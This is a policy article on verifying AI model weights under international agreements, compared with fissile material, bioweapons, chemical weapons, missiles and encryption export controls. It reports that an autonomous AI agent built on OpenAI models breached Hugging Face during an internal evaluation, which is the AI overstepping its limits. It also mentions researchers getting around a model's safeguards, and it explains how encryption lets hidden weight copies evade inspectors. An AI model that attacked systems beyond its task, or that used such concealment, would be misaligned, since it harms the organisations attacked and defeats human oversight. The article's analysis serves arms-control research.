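Inspectors could track the physical drives. ProGrade Digital gives each of its SSDs a unique serial number, and other makers generally do the same. On a first visit, inspectors could record the serial number of every drive in a declared data centre and seal the racks. On later visits, they could check that all the drives were present and the seals intact. This is a form of material accountancy that counts the drives instead of the data on them. It would detect an operator who removed a listed drive, but not one who had copied the data to an unlisted drive. Anyone can buy such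 drives in shops, so inspectors could not keep a complete list for a whole country.

Searching buildings for a hidden drive is unlikely to succeed without a tip about where to look. A microSD card has a volume of about 0.17 cubic centimetres. A small office, 5 by 4 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling, has 50 cubic metres, about 300 million times as much. A state could hide the card in any room in the country or send it abroad.

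Inspectors have a better chance of finding evidence of a copy than the copy itself. They may find undeclared servers or tape libraries, or a computer log showing when someone read the entire set of files. An engineer may also tell them which safe holds the drive, which would spare them a search of the whole country. Such evidence depends on someone making a mistake or deciding to speak, so inspectors can conclude little from its absence.

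### Why the drive gives nothing away

Flash memory gives off nothing comparable to plutonium's radiation. An SSD stores data as electric charge trapped in billions of cells. In many drives, each cell stores four bits by holding one of 16 levels of charge. The charge stays in place without power, so an unplugged drive gives off no heat or radio signal.

Inspectors would learn little about a drive's contents by measuring its charge from outside, even if they had an instrument that could do it. Drives scramble data before storing it, to avoid long runs of identical charges that could cause errors. A drive full of weights and a drive full of films therefore both hold a roughly even mixture of all the charge levels. Drives emit some heat and radio noise when plugged in, but they all do this, whatever they hold. To learn what is on a drive, an inspector has to connect it to a computer and read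 it.

### Reading what is on it

If the files are readable, the simplest way to recognise weights is to look for very large files and compare their hashes with those of the declared model's files, though this finds only exact copies.

BF16 weights also use exponents in a recognisably uneven way, which is why lossless compression can shrink them. Films, photographs and ZIP files do not have this pattern, so a program could scan a drive for it even if someone had renamed the files. The pattern is weaker in 4-bit files, and it shows only that a file probably contains weights, which might belong to a legal open-weight model.

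An inspector could find out which model a file contains by comparing its numbers with those of the declared model, weight by weight. After simple rounding, the correlation between the rounded and original weights would be about 0.99 with the 12% error of the earlier 4-bit example, where 1 is a perfect match, and still about 0.9 with the 46% error of the 567 GB version of K3. For a million weights from two unrelated models, it would typically be within about 0.001 of zero. A match would therefore be unmistakable, but a failure to match would not rule out the declared model, because the owner could have deliberately disguised the file.

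The test requires access to the declared weights, which the developer will not want to hand over to foreign inspectors. Both sides might accept a sealed computer that compares the two files and reports only whether they match. If the files can't be compared, inspectors could run the model and compare its answers with the declared model's, but they would need suitable hardware.

None of these tests works on an encrypted file. An encryption program combines the data with a secret key, and the result looks like random bits to anyone without the key. Two of the three lines of portable drives that Sandisk announced in 2026 include 256-bit encryption, so encrypting a file takes no special skill or equipment. A 256-bit key has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

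Encrypting a single file leaves its approximate size visible, and an unexplained 1.56 TB of random-looking data would raise suspicion. Encrypting the whole drive can hide the file's size too. An 8 TB drive may then look the same whether it holds five copies of K3 or only unrelated files.

An agreement could require the operators of declared data centres to decrypt any drive at the inspectors' request, and treat a refusal as a violation. That would work reasonably well at a commercial site, where most secrets are the company's own and the inspectors can promise confidentiality. But a laboratory like Los Alamos has legitimate reasons to refuse, so a refusal there would not prove that it was hiding model weights.

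### Thefts so far

No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be public as of early December 2026. The closest large cases involve distillation, which means sending a model many prompts and training another model on its answers. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had used distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation leaves the weights on the developer's servers and moves far less data than copying them would. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 GB, less than 0.3% of the K3 download, and leave through the same channel as other customers' answers.

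In other known cases, people have taken documents. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

The lack of confirmed thefts offers limited reassurance, because developers may not detect a theft or may not have to report it. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels. The third is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, and only the fifth is meant to withstand a state that makes the laboratory a top priority. The estimate was informal, and laboratories may have improved since, but at that level they could well miss a state's intrusion.

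Disclosure is also partly voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* for stronger requirements to share information about such incidents. Their example is a breach of Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July 2026 and attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation.

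## How weights compare with fissile material

Fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. States have controlled it for decades, and many proposals for controlling AI use those controls as a model. Fissile material is easier to control than weights, but size does little to explain why, because the amount needed for a bomb is also small.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans many of its inspections around the "significant quantity". This is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope. Dividing mass by density gives the volumes:

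- plutonium: 8,000 g ÷ 19.8 g/cm³ ≈ 400 cm³, or 0.4 litres
- uranium enriched to 93%: 26,900 g ÷ 18.9 g/cm³ ≈ 1,420 cm³, or 1.4 litres

The uranium weighs 26.9 kg because it also contains 1.9 kg of other isotopes. The plutonium would fit in a large mug. An 8 TB portable drive can hold five copies of Kimi K3. The drive has about a seventh of the plutonium's volume and less than a hundredth of its mass, but one person could carry either the drive or the plutonium.

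Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The choice of threshold is therefore partly political. An agreement on weights would need a similar threshold, the smallest file inspectors would try to find, but the evidence for it is weaker.

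### What radiation reveals

Plutonium and uranium emit radiation that instruments can detect from a few metres away. At borders and the gates of nuclear sites, guards use portal monitors, which are pillars on either side of a road or doorway. Plastic panels in the pillars flash when gamma rays hit them, and separate detectors count neutrons. A computer sounds an alarm if the counts rise well above the normal background. Many alarms have harmless causes, because ceramic tiles, fertiliser, cat litter and some hospital patients are slightly radioactive. Guards then use a hand-held detector to measure the energies of the gamma rays, which differ between isotopes.

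Plutonium is easier to detect than highly enriched uranium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains up to 7% plutonium-240, which releases neutrons as some of its atoms split spontaneously. At 6%, a significant quantity emits about half a million neutrons per second, and these pass through heavy metals fairly easily. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium emits only a few dozen neutrons per second, too few to stand out from those that cosmic rays produce. The uranium's main gamma rays have low energy, so the metal absorbs most of them before they reach its surface, and a dense casing can absorb most of the rest.

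A portal monitor can therefore miss shielded uranium. But many ports also X-ray cargo, and the dense shielding shows up on the image as a dark block that officers can open and check.

Even plutonium is detectable only at short range, so nobody can find a hidden store by flying over a country with a radiation detector. Detectors are most useful at places traffic has to pass through and in buildings inspectors can enter. Inspectors also look for traces left behind after the material has gone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that centrifuges producing weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect some distance away. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists isotope ratios among the things inspectors can measure, which can show how highly enriched uranium is.

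Baker finds no obvious counterpart to these particles for AI. A drive full of weights will not set off a portal monitor, and copying a model leaves no particles behind. The computer that made the copy may keep a log, but its operator can delete or edit that log much more easily than an enrichment plant's operator can remove every particle.

### Why accounts work for plutonium

Material accountancy depends on the fact that nobody can duplicate plutonium. Its central formula is

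material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a storage site begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If someone has diverted 8 kg, inspectors will find only 102 kg. The table applies the same method to a developer that begins with 12 declared copies of a model, makes three more and deletes five, while an employee secretly makes another.

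| | Plutonium | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 12 |
| Declared additions | 40 kg | 3 |
| Declared removals | 30 kg | 5 |
| Expected closing stock | 110 kg | 10 |
| Inspectors find | 102 kg | 10 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 kg | 0 |
| Actually diverted | 8 kg | 1 |

The developer's accounts balance although a copy is missing from them. More frequent or more careful counting of the declared copies would not help.

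Accountancy for plutonium has limits too, because every measurement has some error. A plant that processes 800 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose a significant quantity without being able to tell the loss from measurement error. The IAEA lists hiding a diversion in the material unaccounted for as one concealment method, and also watches for "protracted diversion", in which someone takes many small amounts over time. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as measurements.

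The US government's accounts show how large the errors can become. The US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012) puts total production and acquisitions at 111.7 tonnes. Removals came to 14.0 tonnes, including 7.8 tonnes discarded as waste and 3.4 tonnes used in wartime and in tests. Classified transactions and rounding added 0.1 tonnes. The government should have had 97.8 tonnes left, but its accounts showed 95.4. The difference of 2.4 tonnes is 2.1% of the total produced or acquired, and equals 300 significant quantities.

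The missing plutonium, enough for 300 bombs, was not necessarily stolen. Measurements were poor before about 1970, and the department thinks operators threw away more plutonium than they recorded. It attributes 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes missing at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, to waste sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. Workers who cleaned out Rocky Flats and Hanford, another old site, also recovered 0.4 tonnes that had been counted as missing in 1994.

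The department estimates that the waste contains 9.7 tonnes of plutonium, 1.9 tonnes more than the accounts record as discarded, which would explain most of the gap. But waste is hard to measure. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes discarded by 2009. That is 4.9 tonnes more than the accounts record, or twice the amount missing. If this estimate is right, the government must also have produced more plutonium than it recorded.

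A foreign inspector could not use these accounts to rule out a hidden American stockpile of a few dozen bombs. For a country with a large, old weapons programme, proving that no plutonium is hidden may be as hopeless as proving that no weights are hidden. Accountancy works much better in a country with a few modern reactors and good records from the start. Even the American discrepancy was useful, because the department learned from it roughly how much plutonium to look for and at which sites. A developer's accounts would give no such clue about a secret copy.

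Inspectors can also confirm that an owner has disposed of fissile material. The IAEA can end its checks on material that the owner has used up or diluted beyond recovery. If a state dilutes 500 kg of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel while inspectors watch, it has 500 kg less for bombs. Deleting a copy of a model doesn't give the same assurance, because other copies may exist.

### Large plants and large data centres

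Fissile material is also easier to control because making it takes large, specialised plants. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and to concentrate it, a plant has to separate isotopes with almost the same chemical and physical properties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this separation the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms in reactors, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the used fuel, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Satellites can photograph such plants, and inspectors can compare the plants' layout with the plans the state has declared.

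States have still hidden some. Baker reports that an earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. In every such case, outsiders discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon. The IAEA responded in the 1990s by looking for undeclared activity across whole countries, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system. However, there are at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a successful one might still be secret.

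Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, requires large, specialised sites that outsiders can detect and monitor. Some training sites use as much electricity as a city. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this comparison and cites a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus powered by a nuclear plant. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that enrichment and training also both need a lot of capital, have peaceful and harmful uses, and depend on inputs whose quality can be expressed as a number.

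Unlike fissile material, model weights can be copied once training has finished. Suppose an enrichment plant can produce 100 kg of uranium-235 a year in highly enriched uranium. That is four significant quantities, so the state can get at most 40 from that plant in ten years. If inspectors close the plant, the total stops growing. Inspectors who watch a data centre train a model learn that the model exists, but they can't infer a limit on the number of copies. Anyone with the files can make another copy of K3 in under half an hour, and closing the data centre would not affect copies that had already left it.

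Each new bomb needs new fissile material, but one set of weights can be copied to any number of machines. Each machine needs its own chips, so chips are a closer counterpart to fissile material than weights are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. NPSGlobal's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* instead calls weights the "fissile core" of AI, because releasing them hands over the ability to use the model. This describes the danger fairly, but it could mislead a treaty designer into expecting that weights can be counted like fissile material.

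Inspectors would also have less time to respond to a diversion of weights. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the necessary facilities exist and everything else is ready:

| Starting material | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
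| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 3–12 months |

The agency uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. Someone with a finished model and suitable chips could start using it once the files had loaded, probably within an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to prevent the diversion or find the chips beforehand. An early training checkpoint would be more like low-enriched uranium, because it would need weeks of further work on hardware that inspectors might notice.

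### Old plutonium and old models

Time helps inspectors looking for hidden AI weights more than those looking for hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of 24,100 years, so a hidden store loses about 0.14% of it in 50 years, and plutonium that a state hid in 1975 is still a concern today. The US government lost only 0.5 tonnes of its plutonium to decay in 65 years.

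An old model's files can last just as long if the owner occasionally copies them to a new drive, but their value depends on what everyone else has. A secret copy of GPT-4, for example, would give a state little advantage now that anyone can download K3. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of an AI model rises and falls with its performance. The article acknowledges that this could change if a future superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead.

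An inspector may therefore need to worry about a particular model for only a few years, unless the agreement also halts progress. But the owner can keep improving an old copy through post-training, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

A model can also remain dangerous after better ones overtake it. If it can find flaws in today's software, it will be less useful to an attacker once developers have fixed them. But a model that can guide someone through making a dangerous chemical will still be able to do so in ten years. The aging of models therefore helps inspectors more when an agreement is meant to stop one state from getting ahead than when it is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

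### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Baker makes a detailed case for applying lessons from nuclear arms control to the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verification would be no worse than those that states have already overcome. For example, governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

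Preparing requires ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that states can expand later. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. At first, inspectors checked only research reactors, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

Later papers have borrowed more specific ideas from nuclear inspection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that monitoring hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. The IAEA works to a similar standard, promising credible assurance rather than certainty.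 Harack and colleagues recall that US Secretary of State George Shultz testified that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" when he defended a missile treaty in 1988.

Critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for AI governance to borrow from nuclear governance. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the IAEA as a model for AI, although the head of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general had both suggested a similar agency. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. It recommends focusing on norms of responsible behaviour.

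AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that others cannot get elsewhere. In its view, AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips needed.

Baker responds that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which should make chips easier to control. AI Frontiers agrees that the chip supply chain is concentrated but expects this to be temporary. Ansari, who supports controls on hardware, also thinks the opportunity for them is shrinking. The most useful monitoring technology could take up to four years to develop and another four to deploy widely, and by then chip production may be less concentrated.

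Another objection is that AI systems are harder to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No equivalent method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but judging an AI system's capabilities may require an inspector as capable as the system.

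Limiting the hardware or computation used for training avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips without judging what a model can do. But these limits do not cover models that already exist.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that most uses of it do not require the technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies theories of deterrence and stability, examples of bold proposals that governments took seriously, and warnings about what fails. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

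Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. The article is responding to critics who say that this line is clear for nuclear technology but not for AI. The two official thresholds for plutonium support the article's argument.

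These replies do not fully answer AI Frontiers' practical concern that talk of an "IAEA for AI" leads people to expect too much control over the spread of models and takes effort away from more workable rules. The nuclear record also supports modest expectations, since Harack and colleagues conclude that Cold War arms control only somewhat restrained the build-up of nuclear weapons.

The two sides are closer on weights than they seem. Baker writes about training and does not show that inspectors could find a stored copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* develops the comparison between chips and uranium, but Hatz reports that it sees no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights and warns that such a release could undermine controls on hardware. A treaty designer can therefore borrow declarations and site inspections from nuclear agreements for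 the training stage, but cannot use accountancy to rule out secret copies.

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep weights inside guarded data centres comes closest to treating them like fissile material. It would require another state to be able to verify that the security works, even against insiders. Scher and Thiergart warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

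The table compares one significant quantity of each material with one copy of K3. The ranges for K3 run from a microSD card to an 8 TB portable drive.

| | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium (93%) | Weights of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 8 kg | 27 kg | 0.26–50 g |
| Volume | 0.4 litres | 1.4 litres | 0.0002–0.05 litres |
| Signature | Neutrons and gamma rays, at short range | Weak gamma rays, few neutrons | None in storage |
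| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Takes minutes to hours and leaves no shortfall |
| Production site | Reactor and reprocessing plant | Enrichment plant | Large data centre for training, none for further copies |
| Loss of value | About 0.14% of plutonium-239 decays in 50 years | Negligible | Lead can disappear within months or years, but abilities remain |

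## How weights compare with other controlled items

Unlike weights, plutonium gives off radiation and cannot be copied. Biological agents and encryption software, which states have also tried to control, are more like weights because biological agents multiply and encryption software is a computer file. Missiles and bombers are the least like weights, and inspectors have had the most success with them.

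### Biological agents

A sealed vial a few centimetres long can hold enough of a microbe to start a weapons programme, because the microbe can multiply. *E. coli*, a mostly harmless gut bacterium, can double every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate, one cell could have a trillion descendants in about 13 hours. As with weights, a theft may leave no shortfall, since the laboratory can replace what was taken, so inspectors can't rely on accounting by mass. Unlike weights, microbes mutate as they multiply, and growing them in bulk takes equipment and skill.

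A closed vial of a pathogen gives off nothing a detector could pick up from outside. An inspector who opens it can learn more than they could from an encrypted drive, because genetic tests can identify the species and often the strain.

Even a government that wants to comply with controls can lose track of vials. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two laboratories, in the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2014, staff clearing out a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow.

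The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, partly because the ban depends on purpose. The same fermenter can be used legally to make vaccine or illegally to make a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge intentions as well as count equipment. The Soviet Union also opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments, which mostly doubted that biological weapons had much military use, settled for a treaty without them. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

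From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. Under the chairman's final draft, states would each year have declared their most relevant sites, including biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and asked about doubtful declarations. Any member could also have requested an investigation of a suspected violation, even at an undeclared site.

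The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets without catching a determined violator. Supporters replied that a violator would at least have to keep illegal work away from every declared site, which would slow the work and raise its cost. Both arguments would apply to visits to AI laboratories. Governments returned to the subject in a working group they set up in 2022.

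Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had been running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the government founded in the 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the contents of the fermenters.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After President Yeltsin admitted a military cause in 1992, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

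The best information about the programme came from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and its deputy director, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. Between those dates, British and American experts visited four of the sites. They saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts still denied that the work was offensive.

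### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons do not reproduce, and an army needs them in bulk. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have declared about 72,000 tonnes of them, including 40,000 tonnes in Russia and almost 28,000 in the United States. Stocks of this size need guarded depots, and the plants that make the weapons leave residues that chemists can identify.

Chemical weapons control relies on a kind of accounting that fails for weights. A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its stocks and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit each depot, compare the shells and containers with the declared list, take samples and seal what they have counted. They also watch the destruction to check that nothing taken from the depot goes missing. The United States finished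 destroying the last declared stocks in July 2023.

The OPCW also inspects ordinary industry. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A site can be inspected if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of chemicals on the list for the most widely used ones. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. None did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

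Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed. Inspectors spent the next decade trying to establish whether the declaration was complete. Some of their samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and in 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, but 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had raised were still open in 2024. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, beyond the fewer than 30 that Syria had declared.

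The inspectors knew within a few years that the declaration was wrong, but could not find out what was missing. With weights, even knowing that a declaration was wrong would be difficult, because copying leaves no such traces.

A smaller holding escaped notice in Russia. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all 40,000 declared tonnes of its chemical weapons. Less than six months later, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The attackers had used a fake perfume bottle, which inspectors could have missed even if they had measured every declared tonne correctly.

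### Missiles and bombers

An American Minuteman III missile is 18 metres long and weighs about 36 tonnes. A B-52 bomber has a wingspan of 56 metres. Each takes a factory to build, and satellites can see the silos, submarine bases and runways that such weapons use. Since the 1970s, American and Russian treaties have therefore relied on satellites to check compliance and forbidden each side to interfere with the other's.

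New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty counted the warheads actually loaded on missiles. Inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host opened its nose so they could count the covered warheads inside. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A country with 60 such bombers, each able to carry 20 cruise missiles, therefore added 60 to its total instead of 1,200. The rule was crude but easy to check. Countries do not normally keep nuclear weapons aboard their bombers, so inspectors counting loaded weapons would usually have found none.

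Neither the treaty nor any earlier one between the two countries limited warheads in storage. A warhead is small enough to move in a van, and counting those in storage would have meant opening some of the most secret depots in either country. The negotiators instead set limits on what they could see. Even those limits depended on cooperation, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Encryption software

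Software and technical data are the controlled items most similar to weights in form. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. Companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, while the versions they sold to Americans often used 128 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations.

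In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free email encryption program. It used much longer keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

The controls covered software on a disk but not in a printed book. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing source code, the human-readable form of a program, but needed a licence to export a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book in 1995. Two years later, Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version in a set of books totalling more than 6,000 pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and produced a working program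 without anyone having exported it illegally.

Weights are too bulky to move on paper. At 4,000 characters a page and six bits per character, Kimi K3 would take about 520 million pages, which would weigh around 1,300 tonnes if printed on both sides. This is one of the few cases in which the size of the weights is a real obstacle, but someone willing to break the law could carry them on a memory card instead.

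Opponents also went to court. Lawfare recounts the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. He sued the government in 1995, arguing that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A district court agreed, as did two of the three judges on an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the case never produced a final precedent. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

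Lawyers disagree about whether the argument extends to weights. The Lawfare article argues that it does not, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The dispute matters most for bans on publishing weights, because a state that hides a copy is not trying to express anything.

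In 1996, President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. In January 2000, the department removed most of the remaining restrictions on published source code and commercial products. By then the controls were hurting American companies more than foreign users. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

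The controls did have some effect. For years, ordinary people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption because that was what American companies were allowed to export. But the controls did not stop anyone who made an effort to get stronger encryption.

Weights should be easier to control than encryption in two respects. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a competent programmer in any country could write a new program without copying an American one. Nobody can write a frontier model's weights this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on this difference in its 2025 rule, arguing that a hostile state without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model. People also had good reason to share the encryption program PGP, which was more useful when others had it too. A state with a secret copy of a frontier model would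 probably want to keep it to itself.

### Export controls on model weights

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These controls put the burden on exporters, who must apply for a licence or face penalties, rather than on officials to look for every copy.

The January 2025 rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Companies could send such weights to 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, without a licence if the recipient met security requirements. Officials would normally refuse a licence for other destinations, although companies based in the United States or a partner could still store weights in most of those destinations. The Bureau said it was strict because weights are easy to copy, and if someone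 diverted a set even once, it would be hard to stop copies from spreading around the world.

Several details dealt with the ways in which a model can change form or origin:

- The rule covered weights trained abroad if the developer used chips subject to American controls.
- For those foreign-made weights, it stated that fine-tuning or quantization did not remove a model from control. A 600 GB version would have needed a licence just as the 16-bit original did.
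- A developer could fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the model's training operations, whichever was higher.
- Cloud companies had to treat it as a warning sign if the American subsidiary of a company based outside the partner countries asked them to train a model above the threshold.

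The rule did not restrict access to a model over the internet. The Bureau wanted foreign customers to be able to use American models without holding the files.

The Bureau based the rule's threshold on training computation, as a stand-in for ability, and expected the next generation of models to exceed 10^26 operations. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, so the rule would not have covered them. A threshold in bytes would have been even worse, because quantization can shrink a file by three quarters in an afternoon.

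The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in place for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it.

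A month later, the Commerce Department restricted two models without using the rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic employees in the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

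Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two parts of the department's order unprecedented. The department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it treated remote access as an export. In three earlier opinions, its Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

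The order took effect at once because customers could reach the models only through services that Anthropic could switch off. It would have had no effect on a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

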